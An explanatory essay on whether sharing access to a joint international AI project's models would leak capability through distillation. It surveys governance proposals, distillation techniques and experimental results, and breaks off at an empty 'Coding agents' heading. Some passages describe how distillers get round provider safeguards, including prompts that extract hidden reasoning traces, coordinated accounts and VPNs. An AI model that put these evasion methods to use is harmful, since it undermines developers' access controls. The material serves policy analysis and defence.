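# Distillation of a joint international AI project's models by outside developers

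## What a joint AI project would share, and the argument that sharing leaks capability

A joint international AI project is a body that several states set up to develop frontier AI together. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Member states pool money, chips and researchers, and each gets an agreed right to the models or to the profits from them. People who propose such projects usually look to the precedent of CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, or Intelsat, a consortium of states that built a global satellite network.

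Sharing a model, unlike sharing a particle accelerator, risks leaking its capabilities, because anyone who can question the model can save its answers and use them as training material. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. US firms and agencies accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this to American models at scale. A private firm can turn customers away, but a joint project would have to give its members access by treaty, and perhaps much of the rest of the world too. The worry is that outside developers would then gain the project's capabilities. Outside developers are companies, laboratories or government teams that train AI models and are not part of the project, including those in member states.

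How serious the worry is depends on what a project would actually share, and the proposals differ a good deal on that.

### Three designs

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a detailed plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", including a draft treaty. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which would get no vote. The US would hold 52%, the other founders would share 15%, and countries "in good standing" would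 share 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies. The US could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model or whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Forethought would encrypt them and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without two thirds of the founders. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveal nothing. With nine founders, six would have to agree. This is mainly meant to stop the US from taking the model for itself. It doesn't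 protect the model's answers, because the model has to be running for anyone to use it.

Countries that stay outside the project can still be in good standing if they have verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's permission, and have not attacked a member. In return, they get cheap but restricted access to models through an API, a share of the equity, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that do not qualify lose all AI-related trade.

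Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and says even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. States that might otherwise steal the weights or race ahead need a reason not to, and access to the project's models is part of what they are offered. That access is meant to protect the project's lead, but it could also erode the lead by letting outsiders distill the models. The draft treaty defines a "secure" model as one that outsiders cannot steal, even with a state's cyberattack, and cannot realistically alter into an unsafe one. Training a student model on purchased answers involves neither theft nor alteration, and if the training stays under 10^27 operations, the student's country could keep its good standing.

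The Forethought note's author calls it a work in progress and says in a footnote that they have grown more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it. This is partly because they now think it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend.

A looser idea is a CERN-like laboratory, a civilian research centre that the member states would run together, with staff from all of them. European officials have made the comparison more than once, including in February 2025, when they likened the European Commission's planned AI research facilities to CERN (The Irish Times, *Europe tries to close the large gap*, 2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that such a laboratory could keep a secret, because staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, would have access to its insights,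 code and models (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). Such access is acceptable in fundamental physics, but in an AI laboratory it would be a larger security gap than distillation, because a researcher who leaves with the training method does not need to reconstruct it from the model's answers.

Bostrom prefers to keep private firms and open up their ownership. In the fullest version of this "open global investment" model, a single publicly traded company develops AGI under the laws of its host country, presumably the US. Anyone in the world may buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Shares with ten or a thousand votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and foreign governments could buy in up to some limit, say 20% for any one country. A state that invests gets dividends and a vote, but no right to the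 model. The company decides whom to sell access to, at what price and on what conditions, and the host government can forbid a sale. Bostrom thinks today's mostly American firms, with their international investors, already roughly approximate this model. If that is right, open global investment would have more or less the same leakage problem that private firms have now, and the company could close accounts without breaking a treaty because it would owe nobody access.

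### A project now starting

In mid-2025 Bostrom wrote that no international governance organisation operated a frontier AGI effort. A European project is now being set up. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion, that operations will start in the second quarter of 2027, and that the lab is meant to build frontier models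 that reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers.

EFAI closely resembles an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) welcomed that plan in *Frontier AI initiative*, citing CERN and its 24 member countries as the precedent for sharing resources, but warned that the laboratory would attract espionage and theft. Under the plan, the laboratory would hand its successes over to private investors once they were ready to take them on, which would make its models available to paying customers.

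Governments are also discussing a body that would oversee frontier AI but not build it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Such a body might need to query other developers' models, but it would not have models of its own that could leak.

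EFAI has not begun operating, so it has no models of its own to distil. Evidence about leakage has to come from private firms.

### Resources, access and profits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three kinds of sharing. States or companies can share the resources that go into AI development (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods). They can share access to finished systems. Or they can share the financial proceeds, for instance through a global fund or a tax on AI profits that pays for foreign aid.

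A state can receive a share of the profits for decades without learning anything it could use to train a model. Sharing resources such as chips or training recipes can directly help an outsider build a rival, but the project knows what it has handed over. Only access to the model exposes its outputs. Access lets people use a model without giving them the means to make one, and distillation gets around that restriction.

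In the GovAI report, Dennis and colleagues list synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for use in training, among the resources that AI developers need. They observe that producing good synthetic data in quantity takes a powerful model, and they present this as a source of inequality, because those with the best models get the best data and so better models. It also follows that giving someone access to a powerful model gives them a source of training data, so sharing access is less distinct from sharing resources than the typology suggests.

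Sharing only money would be the safest way for a project to avoid leaking capability, but it would disappoint many of the states concerned. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary post with the same title as the report, note that money is the most flexible thing to receive but may do little for countries that want technological self-determination, meaning the capacity to build and steer AI themselves. They consider access relatively tractable by contrast. A project that needs members, or needs outsiders to behave well, will probably offer some access.

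Access itself comes in several kinds. Dennis and colleagues name applications, programming interfaces and publicly available weights. Adding the split weights from Forethought's plan, and an arrangement in which users never touch the model, gives this list, roughly from the most exposed to the least:

- Holding the weights. The user runs the model on its own machines, without limits or logs, and can copy or retrain it. Distillation is then a convenience, useful mainly for making a smaller model. Publishing the weights extends this to everybody.
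- A programming interface, or API. The user's software sends requests and collects the responses automatically. One request with its response is an exchange, and an API exists to handle exchanges in bulk, which is also what a distiller wants.
- A chat product or other application. The same model may sit behind it, but the product is built for a person who types and reads, so collecting answers is slower unless somebody automates that as well.
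- Results-only access. The project runs the model itself and hands over finished work. A health ministry might submit a research problem and get back a list of candidate drugs, with no chance to ask the model anything.
- Holding a fragment of the encrypted weights, as Forethought's founders would. A fragment gives its holder no use of the model, only a part in a joint veto: four of the nine founders would have to withhold theirs to prevent decryption. A founder that wants answers needs one of the other kinds as well.

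Results-only access still gives users some model output. A large finished computer program is text that a model wrote, and a developer can train on it. But users can't choose the questions, so they lose most of the output they could otherwise collect.

### The argument in four premises

With those distinctions in place, the case that sharing access gives away capability goes as follows.

1. A model's outputs carry enough of its capability to be worth training on.
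2. Outside developers can gather enough of those outputs, whatever controls the project puts on access.
3. Outside developers can turn the outputs into a working model.
4. That model comes close enough to the teacher, and soon enough, to matter.

Therefore any access that is useful to its recipients leaks capability to outsiders.

The argument depends on all four premises, so a project could avoid the conclusion by defeating any one of them. The word "useful" also matters, because a project could stop leakage by answering no questions. The claim is that it cannot stop leakage and still offer people something useful.

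The first two premises both use the word "enough", and it has to mean the same amount in each. If a student needs *N* exchanges and a distiller can obtain *B*, its query budget, then the two premises together mean that *B* is at least as large as *N*, however hard the project tries to prevent it. The project can try to lower *B* by limiting accounts and traffic, or to raise *N* by changing what the model returns so that a student learns less from each answer. It is easy to show that a student learns a lot from a million answers, or that somebody can covertly obtain a thousand, but neither finding on its own supports the conclusion.

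At the early 2025 prices Dennis and colleagues cite, sending a million tokens (fragments of words) to a leading model and getting a million back cost about $18. They also put the largest known training datasets at more than 15 trillion tokens. Buying 15 trillion tokens of output at that rate, with as much input, would have cost about $270 million. The computing for a single frontier training run may cost as much as $1 billion by 2027, according to an estimate they cite. A rich state could therefore afford to buy an entire training corpus from a rival's model, though it could hardly do so unnoticed. The open question is how capable a student model can become when trained on a small fraction of that output, collected through many accounts.

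Distillation traffic is not hard to spread around in principle. Dennis and colleagues warn that if AI were priced lower in poorer countries, users elsewhere could get the low price by connecting through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. A distiller in a country with no right to access could hide in the same way, or buy access from somebody who has that right. Each additional member state adds legitimate users whose traffic can hide the distiller's, but it also adds a government that could help trace it.

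Turning a model's outputs into a new model takes chips, engineers and usually a decent model to start with. In the GovAI report, Dennis and colleagues stress that the resources of AI development depend on one another, so having plenty of one is of little use to a country short of the rest. They are discussing training data and algorithms, but the point also applies to collected outputs, which are a form of training data, and it counts against the argument that sharing leaks capability.

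The fourth premise depends on how much progress an outside developer would have made anyway. Capability leakage is *S* − *S₀*, where *S* is what the student model can do at some date with the help of the teacher's outputs, and *S₀* is what its developer would have achieved by that date without them. Leakage can therefore be small even when the student is very capable. Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that most of the world already had free use of downloadable models near the frontier. Developers who start from those models have less to gain from a teacher that is only slightly better than from one that is far ahead, so a joint project would be a more tempting target if it built a large lead.

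How large a leak must be to matter depends on the project's purpose. Forethought's plan aims at a monopoly, and if a pause of a few months is worth having, a leak that brings a rival a few months closer does real damage. EFAI's stated purpose is to reduce European dependence on foreign providers. A Korean or Brazilian firm that distilled an EFAI model might cost EFAI some revenue, but it would not make Europe more dependent.

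### What "inevitable" could mean

People who find the argument convincing tend to put the conclusion as "leakage is inevitable", which can mean at least three things.

The claim that sharing leaks capability can mean that some leakage always occurs. This is very likely true and nearly trivial, and no one would abandon a joint project over it. If a student model can learn anything at all from outputs, then a project with users will leak a little, just as a company leaks a little whenever an employee changes jobs.

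The argument's conclusion can mean that wherever access is useful, enough capability always leaks to matter. The four premises support this reading as written, because the second includes the words "whatever controls". This is a very strong claim, since a single workable arrangement that gave members useful service and kept the leak small would refute it. Results-only access is an obvious candidate.

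The claim that serious leakage is unavoidable can also mean that no control the members would accept prevents it. This version is weaker because it allows that some controls work and holds only that the members would reject them. Suppose results-only access does stop the leak, but the member states joined to build their own products on the model and would leave rather than accept that restriction. Serious leakage would then be technically avoidable but politically unavoidable. Changing the argument's second premise to read "whatever controls the members will tolerate" gives this version.

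The version of the argument that matters to treaty drafters is about what governments would give up for the sake of a lead, and it is also the hardest to test. An experiment can measure how much a student model learns from a given set of answers, but not what a government would sacrifice, and governments will differ. A state that joined for better hospital software can accept an arrangement that shares only finished results, but a state that joined to build its own AI industry cannot. Being able to train models on the project's answers may be a large part of why the second state joined.

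## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

The more a student model can learn from each exchange, the fewer exchanges it needs. The original form of distillation gave the student far more information per exchange than an ordinary user of a commercial model gets today, and later forms are mostly ways to train a student without that extra information.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

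Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer the abilities of a large, slow network to a small one that a company could afford to run for many users. Their networks were classifiers, which take an input such as a picture and give a probability to every possible label. Ordinary training uses only the correct label. The paper points out that the probabilities a trained network gives to the wrong labels are informative too. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. Ratios like these show how the large network generalises, and a small network can copy them.

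The difficulty is that such small probabilities hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore enlarged them with a setting called the temperature. A classifier first computes a score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = exp(*v*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *v*ᵢ is the teacher's logit for label *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum over all labels *j* makes the probabilities add up to one. In normal use *T* is 1. Suppose the logits for "BMW", "garbage truck" and "carrot" are 10, 4 and 0. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At *T* = 5 they are about 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but the smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from.

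The student has logits of its own, and the same formula turns them into probabilities *q*ᵢ(*T*). Training adjusts the student's weights to make this loss as small as possible:

*L* = (1 − *w*) · *T*² · [−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*T*) log *q*ᵢ(*T*)] + *w* · [−log *q*ₖ(1)]

The first bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary training loss, which rises as the student's probability for the correct label, *k*, falls at normal temperature. The weight *w* sets the balance between them. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small *w*, and a developer who doesn't know the correct labels can set it to zero. A high temperature weakens the first bracket, because the correction to each student logit is (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/*T*, and at high temperatures the gap between *q*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T*. Multiplying by *T*²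 keeps the balance about the same whatever temperature the developer picks.

In one test on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples they used to train the student. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

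A language model is also a classifier whose labels are tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so a developer can apply the same kind of loss at every position in a text. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on refining language models after pre-training, that this often requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. If their tokenizers differ, the two models assign probabilities to different sets of tokens.

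### What an outsider can do with text

An outside developer usually has neither the probabilities nor a matching tokenizer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that early APIs commonly returned token probabilities, but many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. Closed AI agents don't expose them either, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on distilling such agents, concludes that distillers have to work through text alone.

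Text carries a weaker version of the same signal, because the teacher draws each token at random from the hidden probabilities. If the teacher gives one continuation a 90% chance and another 10%, the first will appear in about 900 of a thousand answers and the second in about 100, and a student trained on those answers ends up near the same split. So with enough samples, training on text pulls the student towards the same target as matching probabilities does, but it takes more data. In one of Hinton's examples, the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. A thousand samples would almost certainly miss that, whereas the full distribution shows it at once. Hiding the probabilities therefore raises *N*, the number of exchanges a student needs, but does not make distillation impossible.

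The simplest way to use the teacher's text is to fine-tune the student on collected answers. The developer assembles prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards bad responses and trains the student, an existing model, to predict the rest token by token. The loss for one answer is −Σₜ log *q*(*u*ₜ | *x*, *u*₁ … *u*ₜ₋₁), where *x* is the prompt, *u*ₜ is the answer's *t*-th token, and *q* is the probability the student gives that token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. *SODA* (2026), a paper on a newer technique, describes this as the standard approach when an API returns only text, and gives the early chat models Alpaca and Vicuna as examples.

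The developer does have to find the prompts, which Lambert's post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes as often the hardest part now. Libon and colleagues therefore give a distiller two budgets, one for queries and one for distinct prompts. A distiller with many queries but few good prompts can send each prompt several times and keep the best answer.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces works in the same way but uses richer text. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student very little about solving the next problem, whereas a trace shows the intermediate steps. The distiller needs an interface that returns the trace, but Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic now return summaries instead. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert says that some distillers try to extract the hidden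 traces with prompts designed to get round the restriction, while others switch to models with public weights, which they can run themselves and record in full. A distiller can also ask the teacher to invent a trace. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that told its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the reasoning that actually produced the response, but a student can learn from any sound reasoning that leads to the answer.

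A third use of the teacher is as a grader for reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a formula that shows where the scores go in. The model attempts a question several times, attempt *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

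Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. The teacher only has to supply a score or a judgment of which answer is better, so hiding its reasoning would not prevent this kind of training.

Training on a teacher's marks can require a lot of them, though. DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. It marked them with automatic rules, because software can check a mathematical answer or run a program. A distiller who asked a teacher to mark every attempt would need as many exchanges. The distiller could instead collect a limited set of verdicts and train a separate reward model to imitate them. For R1's training in general helpfulness, DeepSeek had its own earlier model, V3, compare pairs of answers four times each, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.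 That required at least 264,000 verdicts, after which the reward model could mark new answers without V3. In his post, Lambert doubts that outsiders gain much from using the strongest closed models as graders, because he considers the method messy, the improvement modest and the price too high.

A developer can build a grader from a teacher model's ordinary answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts. They had the student model answer the same prompts and trained another model, the discriminator, to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The discriminator's score served as the student's reward, and both models kept improving as they trained against each other.

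A student fine-tuned only on a teacher's good text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Lambert's textbook compares this to imitation in robotics and games, where the accumulated error can grow with the square of the task's length, but treats the comparison as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says a remedy requires feedback that comes from the teacher's text but applies to what the student is writing now. The method of Ye and colleagues provides that feedback from a fixed set of saved answers, so closing the distiller's account after the collection would not interrupt the training.

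Finally, the teacher can write the tasks. Reinforcement learning needs many problems with a way to check the solutions, and a strong model can produce both. DeepSeek used a model in a similar way when it prepared R1's first fine-tuning examples, for which it wanted only correct solutions. It took 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that don't publish their test cases, had its model V2.5 write programs to generate tests, and used known correct solutions to filter out bad ones. The teacher has to supply only a usable problem or test. It doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, because in reinforcement learning with such tests, the reward comes from running the student's code. One exchange with the teacher can also provide a lot of training, since the student can attempt the same problem many times.

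### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese developers, which it says were collecting training material. It did not say how long the exchanges were. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 32 billion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts that model's pre-training data at 14.8 trillion tokens, about 460 times as much.

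An exchange in which a model works on a large program may be much longer than assumed. But even if every exchange ran to 32,768 tokens, the limit DeepSeek set for R1's attempts in the first stage of reinforcement learning, the total would be only about 3.5% of V3's pre-training data.

Thirty-two billion tokens is a lot of data for fine-tuning. Lambert's textbook estimates about 10 million tokens for the data used to fine-tune Alpaca, 500 million for Tülu 3, a later public dataset, and 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning data from 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, less than a tenth of the number of exchanges Anthropic counted. The 32 billion tokens would also be cheap, costing about $580,000 with as much input, at the early 2025 price that Dennis and colleagues cite for output and input.

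Distilled data on this scale can therefore shape a model after pre-training but cannot replace pre-training. A model learns language and most of its factual knowledge from trillions of tokens of varied text. DeepSeek used 1.33 trillion tokens even for a small test model, about forty times the 32 billion. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how to use what it has learned, for example to work through a problem in steps or operate software tools. In V3's official training run, all the training after pre-training and the extension to longer texts took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours, under 0.2%. That figure excludes the work of building R1, the model from which V3 learned to reason, and developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning considerably. Lambert argues that distillation matters less as a result, because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is now only the start of a long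 process.

Token counts are a poor measure of the value of training data. A distiller can request examples of exactly the skills its model lacks, while most web pages only repeat material the model has already been trained on many times. But the distiller still needs a base model to train on the outputs.

### What falls outside the definition

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, with all its abilities. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that a distiller does not break into the developer's systems or obtain the weights or source code. The distiller ends up with a different model, which is likely to resemble the teacher most on the kinds of questions the distiller asked.

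A firm that distils its own large model into a small one has much better training material than an outsider. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how DeepSeek built V4 by training a separate expert model for each domain, then having the experts score every token that a single student model generated. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models to match a larger model's logits, which took about a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning would have taken. Neither method is possible with only text from an API, so results like these overstate what an outsider could extract. A fairer guide is the small models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other firms' open models on R1's written reasoning, because anyone who can obtain that reasoning can do the same.

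Published research describes a method that readers must apply themselves to get results. The R1 paper gives the training formula and many of the settings, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes the view that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from R1. A developer could use this method without sending R1 a question, so a joint project that published its methods would be sharing knowledge, but not through distillation.

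Distillation is hard to distinguish from ordinary use because a single exchange can look the same in both cases. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any company might send that prompt. Anthropic grew suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An exchange is part of distillation if the user later trains another model on the answer, but that happens on the user's own machines, where the provider can't see it.

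The definition also applies whether or not the developer has permission. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it gives a standard technique a bad name, and would rather call the misconduct jailbreaking or API abuse. An earlier Interconnects piece, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, suggests that "synthetic data" describes most of today's practice better than "distillation", which once meant matching probabilities. However, capability can leak from a joint project even with permission. A laboratory in a member state gains as much from training on the project's answers with everyone's approval as it would from doing so in secret.

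### Hard cases

A developer can distill the project's model without ever sending it a query. If it buys a million saved conversations from people who used the project's chat product and trains on them, it is still training on the teacher's outputs. Limits on the developer's own queries don't prevent this, because the original users each stayed within their own limits. An access reseller, which buys access to a model and sells it on, would be well placed to keep such logs. However, the buyer cannot choose the questions, and people often ask chatbots for help with emails and homework. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by taking prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and getting new answers from the teacher they wanted, but that method requires access to the teacher.

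Pre-training on the open web is harder to classify, since the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a statement by DeepSeek that some of the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pre-training. If "distillation" covered any training on another model's outputs, it would apply to practically every new language model and be too broad to be useful. A better test is whether the developer selected the text because a stronger model wrote it. By that test, V3's pre-training was not distillation if DeepSeek's account is right, though V3 may still have gained something from OpenAI's models. The test is imperfect, because a filter that favours clear, well-organised explanations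 could select AI-written pages unintentionally.

An engineer may ask the teacher to write the code that trains the student. This isn't distillation, because the code only runs the training process and the student never trains on it. It can still cause capability leakage, since the outside model may improve sooner than it would have without the teacher's help. To prevent this, a project would have to stop helping people program, which is one of the main things they want from a model. The case is different if the code produces training material, because the teacher's work then reaches the student indirectly. For example, DeepSeek's V2.5 wrote programs whose output became test cases, which DeepSeek used to select correct solutions for fine-tuning R1.

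Distillation can also involve a longer chain of models. Lambert describes a developer who uses a closed model's answers to train a small tool that converts PDF files into plain text, runs the tool over a mass of documents, and trains a new model on the result. Lambert leaves open whether the new model is distilled from the closed one. The tool certainly is, but the new model mostly isn't, because people wrote the documents and the tool only copied their words. If the tool had rewritten the documents or added explanations, the new model would be learning partly from text that a model composed, which would be closer to distillation.

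## How much capability passes through outputs

A student that trains on a stronger model's answers usually gets better test scores. Better scores alone don't establish the argument's first premise, because the developer would have improved the student somehow even without the teacher. Capability leakage, *S* − *S₀*, counts only the improvement that the teacher added. A researcher can measure it by training two copies of one base model for the same time, only one of them with the teacher's outputs, and comparing their scores.

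Most published experiments report how much the student's score rose or what share of its initial gap to the teacher it closed, rather than leakage itself. Both figures can be large even when there is no leakage.

### Why a higher score is not enough

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, distilled a teacher with 14 billion parameters into Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion. On a mix of six mathematics tests and one science test, the base model got 18.9% of the answers right and the teacher 42.1%. Distillation raised the student's score by 10.3 points to 29.2%, closing about 44% of the gap. But reinforcement learning without any teacher brought the same base model to 38.5%. Subtracting that from the distilled student's score gives a leakage of about minus nine points, meaning the student did worse with the teacher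 than without one. The figure is rough, since the reinforcement learning served another purpose in the study and used a different set of problems.

Part of a rise in score may also come from learning how to answer test questions. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may ramble or give its answer in a form that the marking software can't read. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, got 0.76% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After fine-tuning on reasoning from small commercial models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, it got between 52% and 55%. Meta's own tuned version of the same model scores about 78% when the prompt includes a few worked examples, so a developer with decent fine-tuning data of its own could probably have beaten the distilled score without a commercial teacher.

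*S₀* also depends on what else the developer could have used, such as public datasets, its own reinforcement learning and other firms' downloadable models. If a free model would have supplied worked solutions that were nearly as good, the closed model leaks only the difference between the two sets. An experiment that gives the untaught copy none of these alternatives will overstate the leak.

### From copying answers to copying reasoning

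Early distillers mostly collected chat answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned student models with up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of such text, much of it from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in automatic tests of tasks that the collected text didn't cover, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the raters mistook for accuracy. Training on general conversations didn't improve the students' recall of facts and sometimes harmed it, though training on several thousand questions aimed at one factual test did improve results on that test. Using a larger base model helped more than adding ChatGPT text.

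The DeepSeek-R1 paper (2025) changed what was known about how much reasoning ability passes through outputs. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. It fine-tuned another copy on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions by R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuned on R1's outputs | Difference in points |
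|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 25.6 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 17.0 |

The last column comes close to measuring leakage, and its values are large on the harder tests. The taught copy scored higher even though fine-tuning it took much less training. But the untaught copy started without any worked solutions, and a serious developer would have written or collected some. DeepSeek also had R1's full reasoning and could choose the best of it, whereas a customer of a closed model today often gets only a summary of the reasoning.

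A student may need very few examples. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), fine-tuned the chat version of the same Qwen model on just 1,000 selected problems with reasoning traces from a Google model. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50%. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen problems produced only 36.7%. The full pool of 59,000 produced 53.3%, just one more correct answer than the selected 1,000 on a test of thirty questions. A thousand solved problems are too few to teach competition mathematics, so Qwen presumably knew most of it already. The traces taught it to work at length, check intermediate results and start again after a mistake. Lessons of this kind require so small an *N*, the number of exchanges a student needs, that limits on traffic could hardly matter.

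### Copying first, practising afterwards

Fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs is quick, so a distiller given as much time as a developer without those outputs can also do reinforcement learning afterwards. The fair comparison is therefore between reinforcement learning alone and distillation followed by reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with several small base models, using the same mathematics questions for every kind of training. In almost all cases, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. The teacher's outputs therefore helped, but a test straight after fine-tuning would not have shown the benefit.

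They explain the pattern with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy more, but distillation improved pass@*k* more when *k* was large. Reinforcement learning concentrates the student's probability on solutions that already work. Fine-tuning heavily penalizes the student for almost never writing something that the teacher writes often, so the student spreads its probability over more kinds of solution, including some that it executes badly.

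Training on a teacher's solutions before reinforcement learning matters because a model can't reinforce a success it never has. When every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries and makes sixteen attempts per training step. Its chance of at least one success per step is about 1.6%. If a few of the teacher's solutions raise its success rate to 5% per attempt, that chance becomes 56%, and reinforcement learning can then improve the student further.

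In DeepSeek's table, copying easily beat practice, which seems to contradict the finding that practice usually beats copying. The most likely reason is that the teachers differed. R1 was about twenty times the size of its student and far better at reasoning, while most of the students in the 2026 experiment learned from a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself practised on the same kind of problem. Copying helps most when the teacher can solve many problems that the student never gets right, which is also when an outsider would most want to distil a joint project's model.

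Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to combine the two methods only in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and they tested only mathematics. Acikgoz and colleagues found less benefit from training on a teacher's text. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the teacher's written solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, it ended between 33.4% and 36.8%, below the 38.5% that reinforcement learning had reached alone. A student that had instead received the teacher's score for every token of its own writing ended between 38.5% and 43.1%, but an API customer usually gets only the written solutions. The comparison with the teacher-free run is again loose because the problem sets differed, but the comparison between the two taught students is better controlled.

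### Coding agents

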